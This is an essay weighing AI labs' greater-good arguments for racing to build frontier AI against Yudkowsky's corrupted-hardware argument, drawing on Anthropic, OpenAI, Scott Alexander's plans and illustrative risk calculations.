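# Do AI developers' greater-good reasons for racing survive the corrupted-hardware argument?

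## Why people may distrust their own greater-good reasoning

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI company he founded in 2021 with other researchers who had left its rival OpenAI over safety concerns. In September 2026 he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of software agents that takes over the internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That autumn, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Amodei has asked the whole industry to slow down, but he has not concluded that Anthropic should leave the field to others. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) explains the reasoning. Its author, Shaya Zarkesh, worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until late summer 2026 and once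 shared that reasoning. According to it, the world is better off if the people developing the technology understand its risks, and anyone who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good has a strong altruistic case for keeping it ahead.

This is a form of the worse-actor argument, the claim that a developer may, or must, do something dangerous because a less careful one would otherwise do it first. Critics often answer with the corrupted-hardware argument that humans should keep to moral rules even when breaking one seems best for everyone, because evolved minds produce such conclusions when they serve the self. Whoever builds the most capable AI stands to gain money, fame and a good deal of influence over what happens next. So a person who moves from "this could kill everyone" to "I had better be the one who builds it" has reached a conclusion that also benefits him.

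Frontier labs are companies that train AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. In a single weekly issue of his newsletter, *AI #195* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Elon Musk's SpaceX is another rival. These companies are competing to build superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, and many expect to get there by recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build stronger models without human involvement. No system can do that yet. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, but also that they might not. Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips in the coming years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). People at these companies fear that humans could lose control of such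 systems, or that someone could use them to make weapons. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2026 an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that AI systems "vastly beyond our understanding" may also be beyond human control (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

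### The revolutionary who means what he says

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and the dangers of AI, published the corrupted-hardware argument in two blog essays in October 2008. The first, *Why Does Power Corrupt?*, proposes an evolutionary origin for the corruption.

Suppose that in ancestral tribes, men who held power could take more wives and give their children more of the meat. They would leave more descendants, so any inherited trait that helped men win power would spread. A man who admitted that he wanted to be chief for the wives and the meat would find few followers. If he lied about his reasons, he might be caught, because humans are imperfect liars and good at detecting lies. A man who sincerely believed that the chief was corrupt, and that the good of the whole tribe required a change, would be more convincing because he would be saying what he believed.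 Once in power, he would enjoy it and feel that he deserved some reward, so he would take the wives and favour his own children, as the old chief had, without ever having planned to.

The revolutionary in this story is disposed to feel righteous at certain moments and to enjoy power once he has it. He has both dispositions because earlier men who had them left more children. He has no scheme, even an unconscious one, to have as many children as possible. Yudkowsky concluded that people whom power corrupts are not "evil mutants" with a defect that the reader lacks.

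He reported a small example from his own life. A journalist had treated him unfairly in print, and while drafting a reply he realised that he too could tell only one side of the story and nobody would challenge him. The thought alone, before he had any intention of acting on it, gave him a rush of pleasure so strong that he sat still for some minutes until it passed. This is one man's anecdote, and he told it partly to show that the temptation can be resisted, giving George Washington's refusal of a crown as a better-known example.

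It is unclear how much of this story is true. Yudkowsky acknowledged that some would call it a just-so story, and he raised an objection he considered more serious. Hunter-gatherer bands, as he understood them, tend to be egalitarian and to keep any one man from rising far above the others, so there may have been few chiefs to overthrow. Most of the story could be false without undermining the corrupted-hardware argument, which requires that people tend to mistake their own advantage for the common good, whether the tendency comes from genes, upbringing or the flattery of subordinates. Psychologists can test for that tendency directly.

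### The argument in steps

In the second essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky generalized the story. Sometimes people have evolved to think that they are doing X for a prosocial reason Y, but when they do X, other evolved dispositions bring about a result Z that benefits them. For the revolutionary, X is overthrowing the chief, Y is rescuing the tribe, and Z is gaining a chief's privileges. Yudkowsky then asked what someone who knows this about himself should do. His answer can be written as follows.

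1. In some kinds of situation, human minds make an act that benefits the person doing it look like an act for everyone's good.
2. The person cannot detect this by looking inward, because a distorted judgement feels the same as a sound one. Each simply seems to be the way things are.
3. In those situations, therefore, the fact that breaking a moral rule seems best for everyone is weak evidence that it is best.
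4. Breaking the rule when it is not best does great harm, as the record of people who have reasoned this way suggests.
5. A person can follow a rule fixed in advance without relying on his judgement at the moment of temptation.
6. So humans will do more good by keeping certain rules, such as those against murder and against cheating to seize power, even when breaking one seems to be for the good of all.

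The argument depends mostly on its third step, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that out of a hundred occasions on which someone might break a rule for the common good, one truly calls for it. A person with clear judgement feels "this is the exception" on nine in ten of the true exceptions and on one in a hundred of the other occasions. That feeling is right about 48% of the time. Now suppose the person stands to gain from breaking the rule, and the gain produces the same feeling on half of the occasions that do not call for it. The feeling is now right less than 2% of the time, but it feels the same, so the person cannot tell from the inside that it has become less reliable.

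The probability in the second case still rises, though, from 1% to about 1.8%. A biased judgement of this kind is weak evidence for its conclusion, not evidence against it. How much to discount the judgement also depends on how often the false feeling arises, which someone would have to measure.

A natural response to the fifth step is that a clever person could skip the rule by learning about the bias, correcting for it, and then doing whatever still looks best. Yudkowsky distrusted this because the same biased brain would make the correction, and a person who wants power has a motive to decide that he has corrected enough. Yudkowsky also remarked that the people who came to him believing they had outgrown their ethics always argued for less strictness.

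This is also why Yudkowsky worded his rule oddly. It forbids cheating to seize power "even when it would provide a net benefit to the tribe", where a more careful philosopher would write "even when it *seems* that it would provide a net benefit". He considered that version but saw that people would evade it by replying that in their case it doesn't merely seem so. Since the second premise is true, they would be sincere.

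### What someone who accepts the argument need not believe

Someone can accept all six steps and still think, as Yudkowsky does, that only consequences matter in the end. He regards the prohibition as consequentialist reasoning (judging acts by their results) applied one level up, to which habits of thought produce good results in creatures like us. He illustrated this with an imaginary species whose minds err the other way and exaggerate the harm that their self-interested acts do to others. Its members would refuse to breathe for fear of using up somebody else's oxygen. They would need the opposite rule, that the ends do not prohibit the means, as a precaution. Each rule corrects for a bias in a known direction, so the argument has force only where there is reason to think that people's judgement is biased in their own favour.

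Yudkowsky also allows that the rules may have exceptions. In one philosophers' puzzle, pushing an innocent person in front of a train is certain to save five others. He called it a dodge to reply that the question does not arise because no human being can ever be that certain. People do sometimes face such choices, and every legal system already accepts jailing some number of innocent people in order to catch the guilty. He granted that someone might resist the temptation of power and still find that taking it was the only ethical choice. He thought such a person would have a large burden of scepticism to overcome, but he did not say how large. A developer who believes that a worse one is about to win will naturally think that his own case meets that burden.

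One can also accept the argument without calling the reasoner a liar. Someone engaged in motivated reasoning reaches a conclusion because he wants it but believes the evidence led him there, so his private emails will match his public speeches, whereas a liar's may give him away. Zarkesh described Anthropic's founding premise as sincere, its people as altruistic, and Amodei as "driven by an immense care for the world". Even while doubting the company's effect on the world, Zarkesh did not see the full extent of "my own motivated reasoning" until after leaving. This is the testimony of a single former employee, and people who quit have their own reasons to think they see better from outside. But if it is accurate, the good faith of the people who work at the labs does not answer the charge of motivated reasoning.

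Outsiders also have trouble judging greater-good reasoning. A reader commenting on a later rerun of the essay observed that a tribe doesn't need a usurper to bring about what most of its members agree is best. If only a few can see what is best, the rest have no way to tell whether those few are acting in good faith. The tribe then has a reason to keep the rule even if a particular would-be usurper is right, and that reason doesn't depend on any theory about how his mind works.

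Finally, a biased person's conclusion may still be true. A worse developer may be close behind Anthropic or OpenAI, and having a careful developer in the lead may make a catastrophe less likely. These are claims about rivals, technology and governments, and evidence can support them independently of anyone's sense of being the right person for the job.

### Three acts that need the excuse

Developers and their defenders use the worse-actor argument to excuse at least three kinds of act, and the corrupted-hardware argument bears on them unequally.

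Building frontier AI systems is not on traditional lists of forbidden acts, as murder and theft are, so a critic who wants to apply Yudkowsky's rules to it must first show that it breaks one of them. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic's position changed in stages. At first it was unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable, then it meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, gave broader reasons. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and cited science, medicine, business and national security.

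Relaxing safeguards comes closer to breaking a familiar rule, because it often means withdrawing a promise. Zarkesh's example is Anthropic's removal of its commitment to stop work on more capable models in certain conditions without waiting for others to agree. The pressure to do such things comes from the race, in which each developer speeds up or spends less on safety for fear that another will be first. OpenAI complained in November 2026 that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards, and said that its own pause in training that September had come at a "real competitive cost". Labs do sometimes slow down anyway. Amodei delayed the start of Anthropic's next large training run by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

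The remaining act is gathering power, which was Yudkowsky's own leading example. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* reports that Altman, writing in April 2026 after an alleged arson attack on his home, said AI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". (In Tolkien's novels, the ring corrupts even those who take it up meaning to do good.) In September, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, he named two ways that AI could go very badly: people might lose control of the future to AI, or power might become concentrated in one person or one company. Yet the rule as Yudkowsky worded it forbids *cheating* to seize power, and a company that grows by raising money from willing investors and selling a product that people want has not obviously cheated anyone. The third premise of his argument applies most easily to such a company, because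 it holds that leaders' confidence in their own fitness for power is weak evidence that they are fit.

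## The developers' case for staying at the frontier

Sam Altman made the worse-actor argument in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. He had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and his answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, asked whether his firm should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI", a reference to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He suggested that the technology could belong to the world through a nonprofit, with start-up-style pay for the people who built it. The two men and several others founded OpenAI that December, and the email became public through a lawsuit that Musk later brought against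 it.

Altman's reasoning assumes that nobody can prevent advanced AI and that it matters who builds it first. He did not explain in the email what Google would do wrong or why his own group would do better. He also treated the arrival of AI as settled, as if a new competitor would change only who builds it first. But a new competitor can also change when it is built, and people reasoning this way have now founded at least two of the companies in the race.

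The other is Anthropic, which gave a more careful version in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It thought that AI's effect might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to reliably behave well. It justified building such systems itself mainly on research grounds, since some dangers may appear only in large models and some safety methods work only on them. One of Anthropic's methods, for instance, trains a model by having it criticise its own answers against written principles, which a weak model can't do well. Researchers with only small models might therefore spend years on problems that the dangerous systems don't have.

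Anthropic admitted in 2023 that this left it with a difficult trade-off. Safety research on frontier models could hasten the arrival of dangerous technology, while too much caution could leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic also described the evidence that would defeat its case for building AI. If safety techniques looked unable to prevent a catastrophe, its job would be to prove that to the world and raise the alarm, so that governments and others could act to stop dangerous systems from being built.

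Anthropic's shortest statement of the case is in Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants its model Claude to have. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was building what might be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history, and called this "a calculated bet". It argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. It also granted that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic is therefore defending its decision to join a race it would rather nobody were running, and a critic who shows only that the race is bad has not contradicted that defence.

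Amodei also has a reason that doesn't depend on rivals. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, greatly speed up economic growth and bring about "a renaissance of democracy and freedom", according to a passage from his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* quoted in *Who Aligns the Aligners?* (Byrne, 2026). These hopes are a reason for somebody to build advanced AI, but a weaker reason for Anthropic to do it, because if the technology is coming regardless, so are most of the cures. A careful developer can still improve the chance that people survive to benefit from them.

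### How a race to the top should work

Anthropic also claims that its presence makes its rivals safer, which Amodei calls the race to the top. He defended this claim in October 2026 in a long public reply to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI regulation. Calvin had asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and listed nine things it had done in the past year that fit poorly with its reputation for caution. These included making deals for $500 billion of computing power, spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and withdrawing its promise to stop unilaterally. In the text that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei answered that a good fraction of these were "consequences of Anthropic's basic theory of change".

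Amodei's theory is that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that the technology can be built responsibly. He left most of the steps implicit, but they are easy to fill in. A company first needs a model about as good as anyone's, so that customers will pay for it and fund the chips and researchers for the next one. Success also gets the company a hearing, because officials, journalists and engineers elsewhere want to know how the leading companies work. The company then takes a precaution that costs it money, yet it keeps its customers. Its rivals can no longer claim that the precaution would ruin them, and their own staff and customers start asking why they haven't adopted it. Once some of them do, a legislator who wants to make the precaution compulsory can show that several companies already manage it.

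Each link can fail separately. The precaution may lose customers, which would teach rivals the opposite lesson, or rivals may copy the announcement but not the practice. At least one recent case seems to fit the theory. In September 2026 Amodei called for embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside an AI company, and Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since announced it will allow at least some form of them. But OpenAI had also paused some of its own training that month, and it may have agreed to allow testers for reasons that had little to do with Anthropic's example.

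Amodei is also trying to influence the law directly. At the end of November 2026 he published a second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with five principles for AI legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, not just before selling it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control, and the government could block a release or even an internal use. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, raises suspicions about who would do the auditing. But the principles would bind Anthropic too, and most industries don't ask for as much government control as the power to stop a company's internal training.

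Amodei said that the strategy is "hugely more effective" when a company at the frontier pursues it, and that experience had taught him this more than once. Calvin had quoted a blunter version, "you can't do safety from second place", which he attributed to Anthropic as a comment on the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary safety agreement between President Trump and several AI companies. Calvin did not name the speaker, so the quotation can't be attributed to Amodei himself, though Amodei did not disown it. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei agreed that this item and two others on Calvin's list could have been handled better, and took responsibility for them.

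The two wordings support different behaviour. If safety work is more effective at the frontier, a company can weigh that advantage against the danger of speeding everyone up, and may decide to stay a few months behind the leader. If safety work is impossible from second place, the company has to win, and nearly anything that helps it win counts as safety work. Anthropic was closer to the milder view in the years when, by Zarkesh's account, it intended only to stay near the frontier.

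Even the milder view makes the company's conduct hard to judge from outside. Commercial strength is part of the theory, so a compute deal or a custom chip team fits it as well as it would fit ordinary ambition. Decisions that sacrifice Anthropic's money or standing for safety would distinguish the two, and Amodei listed some, such as holding back a powerful model for several months. Mowshowitz accepted that these were real sacrifices, though he thought other considerations had forced several of them. He also identified a disagreement that the list can't settle, which is how hard it is to make AI safe. If it is hard but within reach of Anthropic's methods, then operational excellence and people who care could be enough. If it is well beyond those methods, Mowshowitz thinks things look grim for everyone, and having the best company in the lead doesn't help much.

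### Scott Alexander against stopping alone

One of the most prominent defences of staying in the race from outside the companies is *Against SURA*, an autumn 2026 essay by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has written about the dangers of AI for many years. He coined SURA to stand for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". According to his definition, quoted by Mowshowitz, who disagrees with the essay, SURA is the view that a company must stop on its own if it takes seriously the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), whether or not it expects the race to continue without it. Employees who take the problem seriously should quit, even if they work on safety and even if they think their company morally better than its competitors. A country that takes it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects China, for example,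 to carry on. Alexander objects that people who hold this view have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

He sorts the alternatives into two classes. Plan A, his first choice, covers every effort towards a worldwide pause. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he described rules that could help such a pause hold between governments that don't trust each other. Chip factories, chip buyers and the data centres that house the chips would register with the government and accept inspections. A data centre that trained AI would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, and prove that it was running the code it claimed to run. Eventually the chips would carry software that let either China or the United States halt their work at any time. He compared these rules to America's existing regulation of medicines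 such as Xanax.

Plan C is what remains if no such pause happens. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, broke it into four steps. Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and his summary is an opponent's, but he allowed that from the inside the plan "makes perfect sense":

1. The AI companies that take alignment seriously race now, and widen their lead over the ones that don't.
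2. When AI is about to become superintelligent in a really dangerous way, those companies agree on a pause among themselves. There may be only one of them.
3. They turn all their effort to making a single AI system safe.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the less careful companies catch up.

A company following this plan races now to build a lead that it can use for safety work at the end. If it is nine months ahead, it can spend up to nine months on that work without being overtaken. But racing also brings the dangerous moment closer for everybody, so the plan can make sense only if a month of safety work at the end achieves a good deal more than a month today. It might, if AI systems can do the alignment research themselves by then. In Alexander's picture of success, as Mowshowitz describes it, people reach that point by stringing together enough fixes of the present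 kind. A month with thousands of capable and tolerably trustworthy AI researchers might well achieve more than a year without them. If the researchers aren't trustworthy, the month will achieve very little, and the company will have used up its time getting there.

Alexander expects that Plan A probably won't happen, and that if humanity survives, Plan C will often deserve much of the credit. Mowshowitz thinks this is Alexander's strongest point. An action that helps Plan A can still do harm overall if it makes things worse in the likelier case that Plan A fails. Alexander thinks this is true of a company stopping on its own. The company gives up its lead, and if everyone who worries about alignment quits, only people who don't worry will be left to decide when a dangerous system is ready.

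He also argues that stopping alone makes a worldwide pause less likely. A mutual pause is a trade, and a company or country that has stopped unconditionally has already given away what it might have traded. But a company that halts a profitable product line because it is afraid of it, and says so, gives governments evidence that no open letter can. Mowshowitz regards it as obvious that people who leave the labs and raise the alarm are having an effect. He also points out that Alexander's argument works best against everyone stopping at once. If every careful company quit, Plan C would be finished, but it doesn't follow that one company stopping, or one researcher resigning, makes the outcome worse. Mowshowitz thinks it isn't obvious whether the effect in those cases is good or bad, but leans towards good.

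When Buterin objected to the essay, Alexander replied that he wanted a mutual pause first and a pause among the careful companies second. If both attempts failed, he saw no reason to press the side one prefers to "unilaterally surrender". *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons. Alexander votes for the Democrats as the lesser evil, and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out mid-race so that Republicans win. He thinks war is evil, but wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert. He also wouldn't want a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

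Ben Pace answered with comparisons of his own. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. He asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, people build a social media site as deadly as the one it competes with, planning to make it safe once everybody has joined.

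The two sets of comparisons differ in an important way. A Ukrainian victory does not itself carry a sizeable chance of killing everyone, Ukrainians included, and a nuclear arsenal can protect its owner without being fired, but a company that wins the race has to turn its system on. Pace's comparisons are better if that system would be nearly as dangerous as a rival's, and Alexander's are better if it would be much safer. Neither set helps determine how safe the system would be.

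Plan C also requires the people in the lead to stop when pressing on would bring them more money and influence than anyone has ever had. If the corrupted-hardware argument is right, their judgement will be at its worst just then. Buterin raised the risk that the careful companies would fail to pause, and Alexander accepted that there was some risk of this but not that it was bound to happen. If the alternative is a winner who never meant to pause, the plan needs only a fair chance that decent people near great power will still use good judgement.

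### When staying lowers the risk

Everyone on Alexander's side of the argument is comparing the risk of a catastrophe if a careful lab drops out with the risk if it stays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 30% if the lab drops out. If it stays, it has a 25% chance of winning the race, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. Its rivals win the other 75% of the time, but its good example has lowered their risk from 30% to 28%. The total risk if the lab stays is a quarter of 20% plus three quarters of 28%, or 26%, so staying looks better by four percentage points.

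That leaves out how the lab's presence affects the pace. Another strong competitor gives the others a reason to hurry, attracts investors and shows engineers elsewhere what is possible. If this adds three percentage points to the risk, the total is 29% and staying is still the better choice. If it adds five, the total is 31% and the careful lab would have done more good by leaving. The lab is equally careful, its staff equally sincere and its rivals equally reckless in both cases.

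In general terms, let *p* be the lab's chance of winning and *c* the risk if it does. Let *r* be the rivals' risk if the lab drops out, *r′* their lower risk once its example has improved them, and *s* the risk that its presence adds through speed. Staying is better when

*s* < *p*(*r* − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(*r* − *r′*)

The first part of the right-hand side is what the lab gains by sometimes winning in a rival's place, which is 2.5 points in the example. The rest is the gain from the race to the top, worth 1.5 points. The total, four points, is the most the lab can lose through speed before its gains are used up. The table shows how this limit falls when one assumption at a time becomes less favourable to the lab.

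| Assumption changed | Risk if the lab stays, before any speed-up | Largest speed-up it can afford |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 4 points |
| The lab's chance of winning is 10%, not 25% | 27.2% | 2.8 points |
| Rivals copy nothing and stay at 30% | 27.5% | 2.5 points |
| The lab's own risk is 28%, not 20% | 28% | 2 points |

With a speed-up of three points, staying is right on the first row and wrong on all the others. The remark about second place is sensible in that a higher chance of winning strengthens the lab's case for staying. If that chance were 60%, with the other numbers at their starting values, staying would be right for a speed-up of up to 6.8 points. But a lab mostly raises its chance of winning by building faster and spending more, which is also the most likely way to make its rivals do the same.

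Nobody has measured *s*. That would require knowing how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, or without OpenAI, which nobody can observe. People tend to offer quick arguments instead. A commenter in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, an online discussion thread, put spending on AI safety at $0.1 billion and on AI capabilities at $200 billion, and concluded that a company adding similar effort to both should speed up safety more. On those figures, an extra billion dollars on each would multiply safety spending by eleven and raise capabilities spending by half a percent. Another commenter replied that alignment has proved a much harder problem than capabilities over the last 22 years, and that most people working on it have no plausible way to keep their findings from helping capabilities as well. Both commenters could be right. The calculation also applies only to a company that divides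 its effort about equally, and a lab that plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips would have to count much of that as safety work to meet that condition.

Alexander estimates the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, and he gave "a really good Plan C+" a 90% or greater chance of working. He explained that such a plan describes a much better world than the one he expects, so its risk should be a little less than half of 25%. That is roughly 12%, or an 88% chance of success, which is close to his figure. Still, the 25% is one thoughtful person's guess, and the 90% is a second guess worked out from it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it extremely wild to think that a company could solve alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months. An estimate of how well Plan C would go also doesn't measure the harm from the racing that leads up to it.

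Most of the people with the best information about *c*, *r′* and *s* work at the labs. Someone who has spent years at the careful company will find it natural to believe, without lying, that the company is much safer than its rivals, that the rivals are learning from it, and that they would have been hurrying anyway. In the table, if a lab's real risk is 28% but its staff sincerely believe it is 20%, they will put its allowance for speed at four points instead of two. If the true speed-up is three points, the lab will then stay when it should leave.

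The comparison so far has only two options. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that this is where Alexander goes wrong. Irving prefers a conditional pause, in which one company stops but starts again if the others haven't followed within a stated time. The company wouldn't have to fire its capability researchers, because they would move to alignment and product work in the meantime. It could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with other companies. Irving thinks that Alexander's conclusions don't hold for plans of this kind, and that Alexander admits deep in his essay that his target is the unconditional version.

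The example can be extended to cover a conditional pause. In the case where staying carries a risk of 29%, suppose that a pause the others join would lower the risk to 20%, while a pause nobody joins would lose the careful lab some ground and leave the risk at 29.5% once it resumes. Trying the pause is then better than racing on if the chance that the others join is above about 5%. These numbers are as invented as the rest, and a lab that believed a few lost months would be fatal would put the added risk from a failed pause far higher than half a point. Irving sees a practical difficulty with conditional arrangements because they oblige a company to act, or to promise to act, on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing and why. He does not think companies tend to act on such evidence.

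## The critics' case that the reasoning is self-serving

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". If Sacks was right, Anthropic warns of catastrophe to bend its industry's rules to its own advantage, by getting laws that its competitors will find harder to obey. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* (2026) took a similar view after Anthropic declined to sign an open letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI, Google and Meta had signed it. Anthropic gave public safety as its reason, but the magazine suspected that the company wanted control of the technology.

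Both are accusations of dishonesty, so evidence of sincerity counts against them. Reed Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on long experience of corporate spin and judged that people like Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Other critics accept that they are sincere but think the strategy is bad. In a debate that Albergotti quotes, the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira granted that Anthropic's employees are really worried, but objected that a worried company building AI makes it look acceptable for anybody to build it. His objection did not require anyone to be deceiving themselves, because honest, clear-headed people can choose a bad strategy.

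The corrupted-hardware argument supports a different charge, that sincere people have misjudged the question in their own favour. Critics who make this charge have to explain how the misjudgement happens.

### What Zarkesh saw at Anthropic

The fullest explanation from a former insider is Zarkesh's November 2026 letter to his old colleagues. He started at Anthropic researching how to train models to use computers and was leading an internal infrastructure team when he resigned. He had left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it, and hundreds of conversations with people outside the company strengthened his doubts.

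He credits Anthropic with setting useful examples of safety and openness, and he values its alignment research, its work on regulation and its public warnings about AI's risks. He also praises some recent sacrifices, such as moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But he thinks Anthropic has also done harm. In his view, it pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement by pushing the frontier. He thinks it also sped up AI development in China, because Chinese developers could train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's, a practice called distillation. And he thinks its "dogmatic and hawkish" views of its competitors and of China have hindered cooperation.

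The first mechanism he describes begins with trust in one's own lab. If staff believe the world is much safer with Anthropic ahead, they will weigh every burdensome precaution against the danger of falling behind, and each time the compromise will look small next to that danger. Zarkesh was uneasy about how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk its position. Besides the withdrawn promise to pause, he mentions zero data retention, in which an AI company keeps no record of what its business customers send it. Anthropic decided to end this arrangement and then reversed itself, which he counts as dropping a safety policy because of competition.

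Anthropic's defenders can reply that the compromises were correct. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, saying of the withdrawn promise that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Zarkesh himself sees real value in a competitive position that lets a company influence the rest of the industry. If staying ahead matters as much as Anthropic thinks, a compromise that keeps it ahead may well be worth making.

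The reason for keeping a careful lab ahead is its care, but each compromise makes it less careful. The invented numbers from the previous section show how this can go wrong without anyone lying. The lab starts with a 25% chance of winning the race and a 20% risk of catastrophe if it wins, compared with 28% if a rival wins. Suppose each compromise raises its chance of winning by five percentage points and its own risk by one point, but its staff still believe the risk is 20%. This example ignores the effect of racing on everybody's speed.

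| Compromises made | Chance that the lab wins | Lab's real risk if it wins | Real total risk | Total risk as the staff see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 20% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| 2 | 35% | 22% | 25.9% | 25.2% |
| 4 | 45% | 24% | 26.2% | 24.4% |
| 8 | 65% | 28% | 28.0% | 22.8% |

The first compromise makes the world a little safer, and the second does no harm. Each later one makes things worse, though the staff believe every compromise helps. By the eighth, the lab is no safer than its rivals. A lab could avoid this by measuring its risk afresh before each decision. But nobody can yet measure that risk well, so in practice people rely on their general sense of what kind of company they work for.

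### Needing a dangerous rival

Much of Anthropic's justification for pushing the frontier is that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. Zarkesh worries that this gives the company an incentive to keep a low opinion of its competitors, especially Altman and OpenAI. The more charitable Anthropic becomes toward them, he writes, "the harder it becomes to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds". In the example above, if the rivals' risk were 20% instead of 28%, the careful lab would gain nothing by winning in their place, and its staff would have to ask why it was racing.

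Zarkesh says that as he saw competitors come to share many of Anthropic's concerns, he found it harder to dismiss the possibility that his own work had done harm. One person at a competitor who shared them was OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who according to Fortune (2026) called racing towards recursive self-improvement risky and favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all the companies. Near the end of his letter, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), Zarkesh says that he had once been frightened by how lightly OpenAI seemed to take some risks, but now thinks he had also been prejudiced against Altman.

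Amodei's own hostility to OpenAI became public in March 2026, when the news site The Information obtained a memo he had written to staff. *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) says that he railed against OpenAI in the memo and called Trump a petty dictator. Amodei apologised the next day, saying the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views". The apology was an attempt to placate the White House, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks of OpenAI. The memo shows that the ill feeling is real, but not whether Anthropic's strategy contributes to it.

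A simpler explanation for why people at Anthropic distrust OpenAI is that OpenAI has earned it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, and people with no stake in Anthropic have since said similar things. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in 2026 and called the industry's current path unacceptable. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026), wrote that OpenAI's cultural problems "clearly run deeper" than Anthropic's, and noted that OpenAI had just fired three of its safety researchers. But the case for racing requires a rival to be worse by enough to justify the extra speed, and wishful thinking could easily make the gap seem larger than it is.

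Both views could find support in OpenAI's next move. Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that OpenAI published loss data for its models on 22 November 2026. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text in training, so a falling loss is a sign of progress, and labs normally guard this data closely. OpenAI proposed using the data to help the industry agree on a pace. Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch", because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate.

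He also listed reasons to be wary of it. The loss is only a rough guide to the harm a model can do, since later training and safety filters also affect it, and OpenAI may prefer a measure that favours OpenAI. Anthropic could therefore reject the proposal on good technical grounds, but it would also have a competitive reason to do so, and Zarkesh doubts that even Anthropic could easily separate the two. He expects there to be reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism for slowing down, so a company inclined to refuse could almost always find one.

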